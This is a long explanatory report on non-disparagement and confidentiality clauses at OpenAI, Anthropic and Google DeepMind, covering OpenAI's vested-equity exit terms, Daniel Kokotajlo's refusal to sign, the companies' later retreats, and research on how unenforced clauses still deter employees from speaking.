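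Excluding a former employee from sales of equity can cost her as much as cancelling her units. Suppose she has 2,500 vested units and investors offer $200 for each. If the company cancels the units, she loses $500,000. If it excludes her from the tender offer, she keeps the units but does not get the $500,000, and she has few other ways to raise money from them. She cannot sell them privately without the company's consent. She may not be able to give them away either. A former employee then working at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had not allowed her to donate her equity or give it to a colleague. The excluded holder could wait for a share of the profits, but the first page of the OpenAI agreement carried a warning that the company might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash.

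This leaves a stock-market listing or a takeover. If OpenAI lists in 2027, as Parekh expects, an employee it had excluded in 2024 could end up with more money than one who sold. Exclusion is worse for someone who needs the money sooner or thinks the price will fall. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher who cannot yet sell $700,000 of equity that he believes is overvalued.

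Vox asked OpenAI whether it had excluded former employees from tender offers as a penalty or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The question was about people who refused to sign, so this did not answer it. The reply also fits poorly with a December report in Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's earlier tender offers had been harder for former employees to join and had penalised those who went to competitors. Both accounts can be true only if the penalty was something other than a lower price, such as a lower limit on how much they could sell. Fortune also reported that OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees could take part equally.

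### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The secrecy promise bound only people who had signed the release, so the arrangement stayed hidden as long as nearly everyone signed. Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign. He had worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. On his LessWrong page he wrote that he had left "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI."

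Kokotajlo explained his refusal in a LessWrong discussion that another user, simeon_c, had started by suggesting that AI safety funders should reward him for it. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He added that the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him, and that refusing the exit papers had only kept him from taking on new obligations.

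Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned. She had seen the exit agreement herself. She named Kokotajlo, who had publicly confirmed giving up his equity to leave without signing and was therefore free to describe the choice he had faced. simeon_c later wrote that the forum discussion had plausibly prompted her reporting and asked her to confirm it.

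Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME puts it at about $2 million. If $2 million was 85% of the total, the family's net worth was about $2.35 million, and losing the equity would have left them with about $350,000. These figures are not exact, because the units had no public market price.

It is less clear that Kokotajlo ever lost the equity. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, and simeon_c credited her reporting with getting his units back, but OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity. The dates help explain the conflicting accounts. Under the 2023 agreement, the 60 days ran from the end of employment. If Kokotajlo left in April, his deadline was 31 May at the earliest, so when the first article appeared he had given up the equity in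 the sense that he had decided not to sign, but the deadline after which OpenAI's rules called for cancelling it had not yet passed.

### How much of this was standard practice

Some of the terms, such as the general release, were ordinary. Piper accepted that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley. In the LessWrong discussion about Kokotajlo, one commenter doubted that he could have lost vested equity at all, because companies usually offer extra severance in return for a signature. The former employee at METR had signed the release, assuming it could not possibly let OpenAI sue someone for saying something true and reasonable. Someone who had seen similar forms elsewhere could have signed this one without much alarm.

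OpenAI's form also shows signs of routine drafting. The paragraph on breaches refers to a non-competition obligation "set forth in this Agreement", but the release contains no such clause. Someone may have adapted an existing form without checking it closely. That would support the view that nobody at OpenAI designed the whole package to silence critics, but it does not explain the emails to people who asked for more time.

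OpenAI's exit agreement was unusual because employees who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity, which they had earned over several years. Employees who refuse an ordinary separation agreement lose only an extra payment and keep everything they have earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law but quoted only her, so it is unclear whether the other three put it as strongly.

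The company's best argument is that employees accepted the 60-day condition when they accepted the equity. That argument applies to the release of claims, which the equity papers mentioned, but not to the non-disparagement clause, which they omitted, or to the seven-day limit, which was much shorter than the period the company had promised in them.

### What the executives knew

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 18 May, the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about possible cancellation and said he was embarrassed by it, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He invited any worried former employee who had signed an old agreement to contact him. A commenter on LessWrong pointed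 out that this invitation did not cover Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign.

Altman confirmed in the post that the provision had existed. When Piper had asked earlier whether the company's promise not to cancel equity was a change of policy, a spokesperson had replied only that it "reflects reality". The post is only Altman's own word about what he knew, however, and he had an obvious interest in being believed. His claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but it does not show whether the threat had worked, because the company had no need to cancel the equity of people who signed.

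On 22 May, Vox published documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. Business Insider and other outlets reported that he had signed the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023. He signed it three times, once as chief executive of the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know".

His signature shows that, more than a year before he said he had not known, he approved an agreement containing the 60-day rule and the power to choose who could sell. He may not have read those parts, since the 60-day rule is on page 51 and chief executives often sign long contracts on their lawyers' advice.

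Altman's signature is also weak evidence that he knew about the promise of silence, because the section that sets the 60-day rule mentions only a release of claims. He could have known that departing employees had to sign a release without knowing what his staff had put into it. If by "this" he meant that he did not know the company could cancel vested equity, then either he signed the agreement without taking in one of its harshest terms or his statement was untrue. If he meant that he did not know staff were using the rule to make people sign lifelong promises not to criticise OpenAI, the Aestas agreement does not contradict him.

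The evidence about his colleagues is more direct. The exit letter is short and states plainly that the employee must sign a release to keep her vested units. Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people, and Kwon, listed as general counsel, both signed it. After Piper's first article, Kwon told staff that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier and said, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." He may have meant that they had only then recognised it as a problem. If he meant that they had not known about it, his signature is hard to explain, unless he signed such letters as a formality.

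Vox reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Of the leaked documents, the release links equity to silence most clearly, because it offers departing employees their own vested units in return for a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Lightcap's signature is therefore better evidence than Altman's that a senior executive had approved that exchange, though it also doesn't show how carefully he read what he signed.

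Vox asked OpenAI whether and how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon apologised for the distress caused to people who had worked hard for the company, and OpenAI said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

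## How far OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have withdrawn their non-disparagement clauses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all retreated from non-disparagement clauses since May 2024, but each announced this only after someone outside the company's management had made the clauses public. They differ in whom they released, from which terms, and how firmly. The firmest release is a signed change to the contract, but most people who had already signed got something weaker, such as a memo, a comment on a web forum or an executive's word.

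### OpenAI's memo to former staff

Sam Altman's apology of 18 May 2024 protected people who refused to sign, but most former employees had signed. Altman offered them only an invitation to get in touch and the general assurance that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). A former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI would first have had to raise the matter with its chief executive.

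Five days later, OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told each recipient that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed the release. It also said that it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork" and was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

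When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, and the company did not say how many people the exception covered. Employees who could negotiate a promise in return are likely to be senior, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed people quiet. Some observers guessed that it mainly applied to the people who left to found Anthropic, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

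OpenAI could have let these people speak and still kept its own promise not to disparage them. There is a fair argument for the exception, though, since both sides had agreed to the restriction and a company that keeps its promise may expect the same in return.

CNBC's account mentions no change to the other promises in the release, such as confidentiality and non-interference, or to the release of legal claims. A former employee could now say publicly that OpenAI had punished her for raising a concern, but the release still limited her right to sue over the punishment.

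### Why a notice is weaker than a new contract

Critics asked whether the memo was binding, since it only stated how one side would use an exit agreement that both had signed. Former employees had given nothing in return for the memo and had signed nothing new. It was also unclear whether its sender had the authority to change agreements signed by the chief operating officer. A company that decides not to enforce a clause can later reverse that decision.

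Someone who publishes a critical article breaks no non-disparagement promise if the company has deleted that clause from her contract. If the company has only promised not to enforce the clause, the article is still a breach, and she is relying on the company not to act on it.

The difference between an emailed promise and an amended contract can matter even if nobody sues. A publisher's lawyer who asks to see a former employee's contract will read the ban, and may want more than an old email before approving her article. New owners or managers would inherit the contract and might read the email narrowly. In a dispute, she would have to prove what the company promised and that the promise covers what she wrote. If the contract had been amended, the company would have no clause to sue on.

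If California law governs the agreement, a written release may bind OpenAI even though former employees gave nothing in return, because section 1541 of the state's Civil Code lets such a release end an obligation without payment. It is less clear whether the memo was a release. The spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI would "release former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations". In describing the memo itself, however, CNBC reported only that OpenAI would not enforce the terms, which could mean that the obligation continued and the company had chosen not to act on it.

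Courts can also hold a company to a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. A former employee who criticised OpenAI after receiving the memo would have a good argument that she had relied on its promise, but she might have to pay a lawyer to make that argument in defence against a lawsuit.

Suing a former employee after such a public apology would probably have hurt OpenAI more than the criticism did, so the memo was likely to be enough for most people. The doubts mattered more to anyone with a large stake still to sell, because OpenAI could harm them without going to court.

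### OpenAI's rules on selling shares

The memo protected vested units from cancellation, but holders also need to be able to sell them. In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances" and whether it would force former employees to sell their units at fair market value (Newsio, 2024, reposting CNBC's reporting). He did not think that he and others could yet "feel safe from retaliation".

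OpenAI responded to much of this in June, in a document shared through the software it uses to manage staff equity. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), also a repost of CNBC, describes the old and new rules. Former employees typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell. In at least two tender offers, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI's assurance to Vox about equal prices had not covered these limits.

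The new rules set the same sales limit for everyone and let former employees who had joined competitors take part on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also said it would not enforce any provision that forced holders to give up their equity at fair market value, and that it would revise its documents to match.

In CNBC's account, that is the only one of these changes for which OpenAI promised to rewrite the contract as well as change its behaviour. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since rewritten it. The rest were policy changes, and CNBC did not report that OpenAI had given up its contractual power to choose who can sell.

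OpenAI still lets current employees sell first when holders want to sell more equity than investors have agreed to buy. Suppose investors will buy $100 million of equity, current staff offer $90 million and former staff offer $40 million. If current staff have strict priority, former staff share the remaining $10 million and sell only a quarter of what they offered. The rule applies regardless of what anyone has said about the company, and many people would think it reasonable to favour those who still work there, but it means that former employees cannot count on being able to sell in a given year.

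The June document also left out donation rounds, in which OpenAI had let current employees give some of their vested equity to charity, with a tax benefit. Messages CNBC saw suggested that former employees would probably not be eligible.

OpenAI applied the looser rules to a sale of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024. Fortune noted that this might allow Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei and its head of policy Jack Clark to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. If OpenAI would let the leaders of a close rival sell, a former researcher who had written a critical article had less reason to expect to be excluded, at least from that sale.

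### Anthropic's severance agreements

A few weeks after OpenAI's memo, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. He said he was relying on private information he could not share, and that he knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, confirmed part of this on the forum. He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had since decided that the practice conflicted with its mission, and on 1 June, two weeks after Kelsey Piper's first article about OpenAI, it had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements. Other users asked why Anthropic had said nothing publicly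 until Habryka raised the issue.

McCandlish told people who had already signed non-disparagement agreements that they were free to disclose this. He also wrote that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against those who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. OpenAI's promise had no such limit on subject. A former Anthropic employee could not be sure that criticism of the company's lobbying or treatment of staff would count as a safety concern. When another user asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the clauses on other subjects, McCandlish's follow-up comment did not settle the question. He invited anyone with concerns about an agreement to email the human resources department.

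Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, asked the company to release him from his non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic released him completely, and he then published the main terms. Each side had promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. Unlike in OpenAI's release, the clause itself made exceptions for protected disclosures under British law, reports of crimes and regulatory breaches, and taking part in investigations.

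The secrecy clause covered the existence and terms of the severance agreement, as well as the circumstances that led to Nanda's departure. Under wording like this, a researcher who had left over a safety dispute could not have told the public why she left or why she was not discussing it.

This wording does not fit well with McCandlish's first comment, in which he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, since Nanda's agreement clearly barred him from mentioning it. After Habryka and others objected, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming never to have offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about agreements like his.

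Anthropic was more generous than OpenAI about mutual clauses, at least in this case. It released Nanda from a mutual clause, and McCandlish said the company would keep honouring its own obligations under such agreements. Former employees could therefore regain the freedom to criticise Anthropic while it remained bound not to disparage them. But they had to ask, and Nanda warned that he could not guarantee Anthropic would release everyone who did.

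Anthropic's original agreement was also much milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave Nanda a cash payment for signing and paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. He had no equity to lose. A start-up founder in the discussion said that the severance templates he had received from an investor and a law firm both contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Anthropic may plausibly have used a standard form without thinking hard about what it meant for a company whose stated purpose is safety.

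Nanda still regretted signing. He wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered turning down the money. Once he was free to criticise Anthropic, he remained broadly a fan. His biggest complaint was that the company was willing to advance AI capabilities without explaining its reasons clearly enough. His case suggests that a secret clause does not always hide a serious allegation, but someone with one might have been slower to ask the company for permission to speak.

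### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind concerned a clause that people accepted before they started work or while they were still there. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many employees signed it as a condition of employment. When Nanda left Anthropic, he could have refused its terms by giving up a payment. A DeepMind employee who signed on joining could have refused only by turning down the job, and she had to decide years before she knew what she might want to say.

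Andreas Kirsch says his protected disclosure of September 2026 had changed nothing. The matter became public on 21 October. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Sofia Liguori, who had worked at DeepMind for three years, spoke to the BBC about her resignation despite the restrictions in her contract. Kirsch posted the non-disparagement clause on X the same day. IBTimes UK reports that he said it "forbids any criticism forever" and complained that it had no exemption for protected disclosures.

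Google's first public answers did not address the clause. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson defended the company's process for reviewing public-sector contracts. The spokesperson also said that employees had dedicated channels for raising concerns and that Google had strict policies against retaliation. By then, Kirsch had complained about the clause through a formal channel.

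Liguori's interview led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens of them joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applies after employment ends.

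Google did not date that update, so it is hard to tell whether the protest caused it. If the change came before 21 October, Google had already concluded that the lifetime ban was unnecessary for newcomers but had left it in place for everyone else.

New hires may criticise Google after they leave, though not while they work there. Researchers who joined on the earlier terms still have the lifetime clause in their contracts, along with an executive's assurance that Google will not use it once they have left. They probably know much more than new hires about how Google builds and tests its models, but their contracts protect them less. Former employees such as Kirsch rely on an assurance that Google gave on an internal platform they can presumably no longer use.

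NDTV reported that current staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, which they say would give them legal certainty. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, treats this as the central issue in the dispute, because an employer's assurance that it does not intend to use a provision is different from removing it from a signed contract. Google did not say in its November statement whether it would amend existing agreements.

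British law already overrides the clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, so in practice the dispute is about everything else an employee might want to say. Liguori's objections to Google's military contracts, for instance, are far from certain to count as a protected disclosure.

Spider's Web also gives reasons for some restraint. An employee who criticises her employer is not necessarily impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or disagree with a decision that the company is entitled to make. These are good reasons to treat her warning with care, and perhaps to expect her to raise it internally first, but they are weaker reasons for a lifetime ban on disparagement, especially one that the company says it will not enforce.

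Google could give up the lifetime part of the clause for all its current and former staff in Britain without renegotiating each contract. It could do this by deed, a formal signed document that, under English law, binds the person who makes it even if they receive nothing in return. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by doing so. It may have practical reasons for moving slowly, such as the number of different contracts it uses, but it has not given any publicly.

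It is also unclear how many people the clause covers. The reports concern some staff with British contracts. At least one other former employee, Alex Turner, had criticised Google publicly before the dispute began. Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and resigned in June, wrote in a July blog post that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a classified military deal that it then signed. Financial Express does not say whether Turner's contract contained the clause.

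### The position in early November 2026

None of the three companies has given up its confidentiality agreements. The entries below describe the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2024 and, for Google DeepMind, what Google had said by 3 November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can now speak | Former staff, except those with mutual clauses | Signers with safety concerns; others if Anthropic agrees to release them | People who leave |
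| What the company gave up | Enforcement of non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms; cancellation of vested equity | Secrecy about having signed; enforcement against safety concerns | Enforcement of the clause after employment ends |
| Form of the promise to people who had already signed | Memo to former staff, followed by a policy on share sales | Comments by a cofounder on LessWrong; individual releases on request | Executive's statement to staff |
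| Change to new contracts | No non-disparagement clause in standard exit papers | Removal of the clause from standard agreements under way from June 2024 | No ban on criticism after employment ends |
| What stayed in place | Mutual clauses; the release of legal claims; priority for current staff when a share sale is oversubscribed | Older clauses on subjects other than safety, unless Anthropic has released the signer | The lifetime clause in existing contracts; the ban on criticism during employment, including for new hires |

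## Why a clause can silence people even if it is never enforced

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Google says it will not enforce its lifetime clause against people who leave. Even if both statements are true, the clauses could still have kept people quiet, because a departing researcher has to decide whether to speak before she knows what the company will do, based on the risk as she sees it.

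### The sum a departing researcher faces

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company with $2 million in vested equity and a non-disparagement clause. She wants to publish an article arguing, from public facts alone, that the company cuts its safety tests short. If she considers only her own interests, she will stay silent when:

chance of enforcement × equity at stake + legal costs > private gain from speaking

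If she puts the chance of losing the equity at 10%, her expected loss is $200,000. She also needs a lawyer to read her agreement and answer the company's letters, which costs $30,000 whether or not the company ever enforces the clause. Publishing would bring her a clear conscience, the respect of some colleagues and perhaps a speaking fee. If those are worth $50,000 to her, she does not publish, because the expected cost is $230,000. With these figures, she would publish only if she thought the chance of enforcement was below 1%.

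A 10% chance of enforcement may be realistic even for a company that has never enforced such a clause. A clause with no end date lets the company act in any later year, and a 2% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over five years.

| What the company does | Chance of enforcement, as she sees it | Expected loss | Legal costs | Total | Does she publish for a gain of $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
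| Keeps the clause | 10% | $200,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 | No |
| Promises not to enforce it | 2% | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Deletes it | None | None | None | None | Yes |

This calculation understates the deterrent for anyone whose wealth is mostly in one company, because it treats a 10% chance of losing $2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $200,000. Economists often assume instead that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, someone worth $2.35 million, of which $2 million is equity, would pay about $400,000 to avoid the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo had roughly the same share of his wealth at stake when he refused to sign.

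The calculation also leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If the article had a one in 1,000 chance of preventing an accident that would cost $10 billion, it would be worth $10 million to the public, more than forty times what it costs her. She receives almost none of that. But someone in her position who valued each dollar of public benefit at two cents would count another $200,000 in favor of publishing, and would publish. Even a strong clause will therefore not stop some people, such as those who care a great deal about the public benefit, those who can afford the loss and those who think the company is bluffing.

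### What secrecy adds

When the clause is secret, outsiders are likely to underestimate how many of the people who stay silent are worried. Suppose 100 researchers leave a company over several years and 20 of them have a serious worry about safety. Without a clause, perhaps 15 of the 20 say so, which leaves 85 silent people, of whom 5 (about 6%) are worried. With a clause, perhaps one speaks, which leaves 99 silent people, of whom 19 (about 19%) are worried.

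A journalist who does not know about the clause will take the silence as a good sign, as if the figure were still 6%. If she learns of the clause, she can infer almost nothing from the silence, because 19% is about what she would have guessed without considering it. This also hurts the company, because the silence of satisfied former employees no longer reassures anyone.

In response to the OpenAI affair, some LessWrong users posted dated statements that they had not signed any agreement whose existence they had to keep secret. Anyone who later signs one takes the statement down. The idea comes from the "warrant canary", which communications companies use to signal that they have received a secret government demand. It helps only if many people post such statements before they sign anything, and it can't help anyone who has already signed.

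Secrecy also burdens the person who keeps it. Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) published a policy brief on California's STAND Act, which limits secrecy in settlements of assault and harassment claims. In it, survivors who had been forced into silence described isolation, difficulty finding work and fear of enforcement. Their cases are very different from a researcher's exit agreement, but a researcher who isn't allowed to tell interviewers why she left her last job could easily have similar trouble finding work.

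### Evidence from non-compete clauses

Economists have studied this kind of deterrent mainly through non-compete clauses. Some US states, including California, do not enforce them, so researchers can compare workers with enforceable clauses to workers with unenforceable ones.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a nationally representative survey of about 11,500 American workers. Workers with a non-compete changed jobs less often, and those who moved tended to choose employers that did not compete with the old one. The same was true in states that do not enforce the clauses. Workers with a non-compete looked for jobs and received offers much as other workers did, but they often cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor.

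*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, a 2018 draft of this research by Starr, Prescott and Bishara, reports that employees who believed their employer would sue and win were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to decline an offer because of their noncompete. Employees whose employer had reminded them of the clause were 39 points more likely to do so, and once the researchers accounted for reminders, beliefs about lawsuits mattered much less. The strictness of state law did not predict whether employees saw their clause as a barrier.

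These are correlations, and employers may well send reminders to the people they expect to leave for a rival. In the same draft, 67.4% of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision to stay or move. Many of them may never have wanted to join a competitor, but the figure is still evidence that these clauses don't deter everyone who signs them.

Mistaken beliefs about the law explain part of the effect. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable non-competes are enforceable. According to a review of the study on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes believed they were enforceable, compared with about 70% in states that do not.

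The best causal evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026). The researchers worked with two investment firms in 2023 and sent about 14,000 freelance recruiters an offer to screen eight résumés for one of them, which they call Firm A. They randomized which contracts contained a six-month non-compete and whether it appeared on the first page, with a separate signature, or on page seven. Every contract included a non-disclosure agreement. Firm A had agreed never to enforce either restriction.

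A competitor, Firm B, then offered work to the recruiters Firm A had hired. At first the non-compete had no detectable effect on whether they accepted. After Firm A sent an exit message reminding them of their obligations, moves to Firm B were 36% lower among recruiters with the prominent clause than among those with none, and 52% lower among those with the clause on page seven. Half of the people who opened the page-seven version had spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

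Like OpenAI's exit letter and xAI's termination certificate, the reminder arrived as the job was ending and the person was thinking about what to do next. A clause that an employee skimmed when she joined can start to deter her when the company reminds her of it.

Releasing people from a clause helps. Later in the experiment, Firm A freed some recruiters from the non-compete months early, again at random, and they were 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's vacancy than those still bound. Information alone helps less. When Prescott and Starr told employees whether their own clause was enforceable, many changed their beliefs and plans, but an unenforceable clause still affected their decisions. The memo OpenAI sent in May 2024 probably freed some people to speak and left others unconvinced.

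Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether recruiters with a non-disclosure agreement but no non-compete passed more of Firm A's confidential material to Firm B. The researchers found no increase and could rule out even a small one. Firm A's secrets were mostly other people's résumés, though, and a rival would pay far more for an AI training recipe.

### Evidence from non-disclosure agreements

Research on agreements that restrict speech is newer. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studied Glassdoor reviews of employers before and after California, Illinois and New Jersey stopped companies from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. Its definition of a non-disclosure agreement covers any contract that stops workers from sharing information, including a non-disparagement clause.

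The three states passed other workplace laws at about the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers dealt with this. They measured how reviews changed after each law in industries where the agreements are common, and compared that with the change in industries where the agreements are rare. They then compared the difference with the same difference in states that had passed no such law. A law that improved every workplace in a state would affect both groups of industries and drop out of the comparison.

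That version used about 3.65 million reviews and estimated a fall of 0.27 stars for an industry where everyone had such an agreement. About 60% of workers have one, so the typical effect was 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. The published version puts the fall at about 6%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", and they became less likely to hide details about themselves.

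Worsening workplaces are hard to accept as the explanation, because conditions would have had to worsen mainly in these states and industries, just after these laws passed. A better objection is that the laws may have worked partly through publicity. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effect to news coverage, which peaked around the time the laws passed. They also found a similar, short-lived change after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, when no law had changed. People seem to speak up more when the news covers workers being silenced, even if their contracts stay the same.

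Other studies have found effects beyond review sites. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) reports that press coverage of companies increased after states weakened agreements that covered misconduct. The articles also became more negative and moved share prices more. Most of the increase came from companies with large workforces and high media visibility. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, reports that Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that limits on these agreements substantially increased safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions then improved, which, if it holds up, means that companies behave differently when their staff can talk.

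### How far this carries over to AI companies

Nobody has run a comparable study on AI researchers, and there may be too few of them for one. But a clause would probably deter them more than it deterred the people in these studies. The recruiters could earn at most $60 from Firm A's task, while an AI researcher may have millions of dollars at stake. Glassdoor reviewers post anonymously, but if a researcher publishes a warning under her own name, the company knows who broke the clause.

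Many workers obey non-compete clauses even when ignoring them would get them a better job. Ignoring a non-disparagement clause mostly benefits other people, so researchers also have less to gain personally from breaking one.

On the other hand, AI researchers can usually afford good lawyers, and some have sold enough equity that they no longer worry about the rest. Many safety researchers chose the work out of conviction, so they may value the public benefit at far more than two cents on the dollar. But expertise alone probably doesn't protect people much, since the recruiters in the experiment handled employment for a living and the reminder still worked on them.

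The biggest difference between these studies and the situation at AI companies is the kind of information involved. The three state laws freed people to describe unlawful treatment at work, which seldom involves a trade secret. The studies are therefore good evidence that people criticise a company more when it stops forbidding criticism, but they don't show much about whether the same people would disclose test results that a confidentiality clause still covers.

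### What people said once they could speak

In May 2024, OpenAI told most of its former staff that it would not enforce their non-disparagement clauses. If the clauses had been holding back serious allegations, some should have appeared soon afterwards. The Right to Warn signatories published their letter less than two weeks later, and the specific complaint that reached the press was the disputed one about Microsoft and Bing.

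That complaint came from Kokotajlo, who had never signed the exit agreement. So a non-disparagement clause cannot be the reason he said so little, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined might be. Several of the other signatories still worked at OpenAI and could have lost their jobs.

Casey Newton's criticism in Platformer, that people who sign such letters have surprisingly little to say about what safe development would look like in practice, is harder to answer by pointing to contracts. An employee can describe a good testing process without revealing anything about her employer's. At least one former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had plenty to say, and on the day the letter came out he published a 165-page paper on the path from GPT-4 to AI far beyond human ability. But he wrote mostly about where the technology was heading, so the paper doesn't show what he could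 safely have said about OpenAI's tests.

The disclosures may have been thin because there were no secrets to reveal, because OpenAI never lifted the duty of confidentiality, or because people with strong evidence took it to a government agency and the public never heard about it. The episode is evidence against the idea that non-disparagement clauses alone were hiding a scandal at OpenAI in 2024, but it is a weak test of whether non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses together kept anything important from the public.

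Contracts had not silenced the AI industry by 2026, when staff were speaking up in much larger numbers. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Several researchers also resigned publicly that year, including Google DeepMind staff who objected to the company's military work.

Signing a joint letter is the easiest way for a nervous employee to speak out, though. If a company would punish at most five of the 1,100 signers, each signer faces a risk of less than 0.5%, and one with $2 million at stake has an expected loss of at most about $9,000. The researcher in the earlier example would sign the letter but still not publish her article, even though a regulator learns more from one engineer's detailed account of a failed safeguard than from a joint letter.

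Resignations raise a different difficulty because the public sees only the people who went ahead. Sofia Liguori spoke to the BBC despite a clause forbidding it. Her example shows that someone could ignore the clause, but not how many of her colleagues read the same wording and kept quiet.

### Deterrents outside the contract

Even if every AI company deleted its non-disparagement clauses, employees would still have reasons to stay silent. One is their equity. A researcher who persuades the public that her company is reckless lowers the value of her own shares. If her article cut the share price by 5%, a $2 million stake would lose $100,000. Her colleagues would lose money too, and they would know she was responsible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer connected this to their equity, which could be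 worth millions if the company did well commercially, although some of those employees may simply have thought the board was wrong.

Current employees have more to lose than former ones. An engineer dismissed two years into a four-year equity grant could lose half of it even if her contract has no clause about speech. An employee on a work visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. Few companies build the most advanced models, and the others may be wary of hiring a researcher known for speaking out.

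People may also stay silent because they expect a warning to achieve nothing. Newton describes a pattern he saw at Meta, Google and Twitter, in which a company hires idealistic staff to build safeguards and later loses interest in funding them. Some of the staff speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. An employee who has seen this happen will expect her warning to do much less good. In the earlier example, if she puts the chance of preventing the accident at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the public benefit adds only $20,000 to the value she places on speaking out, and she stays silent.

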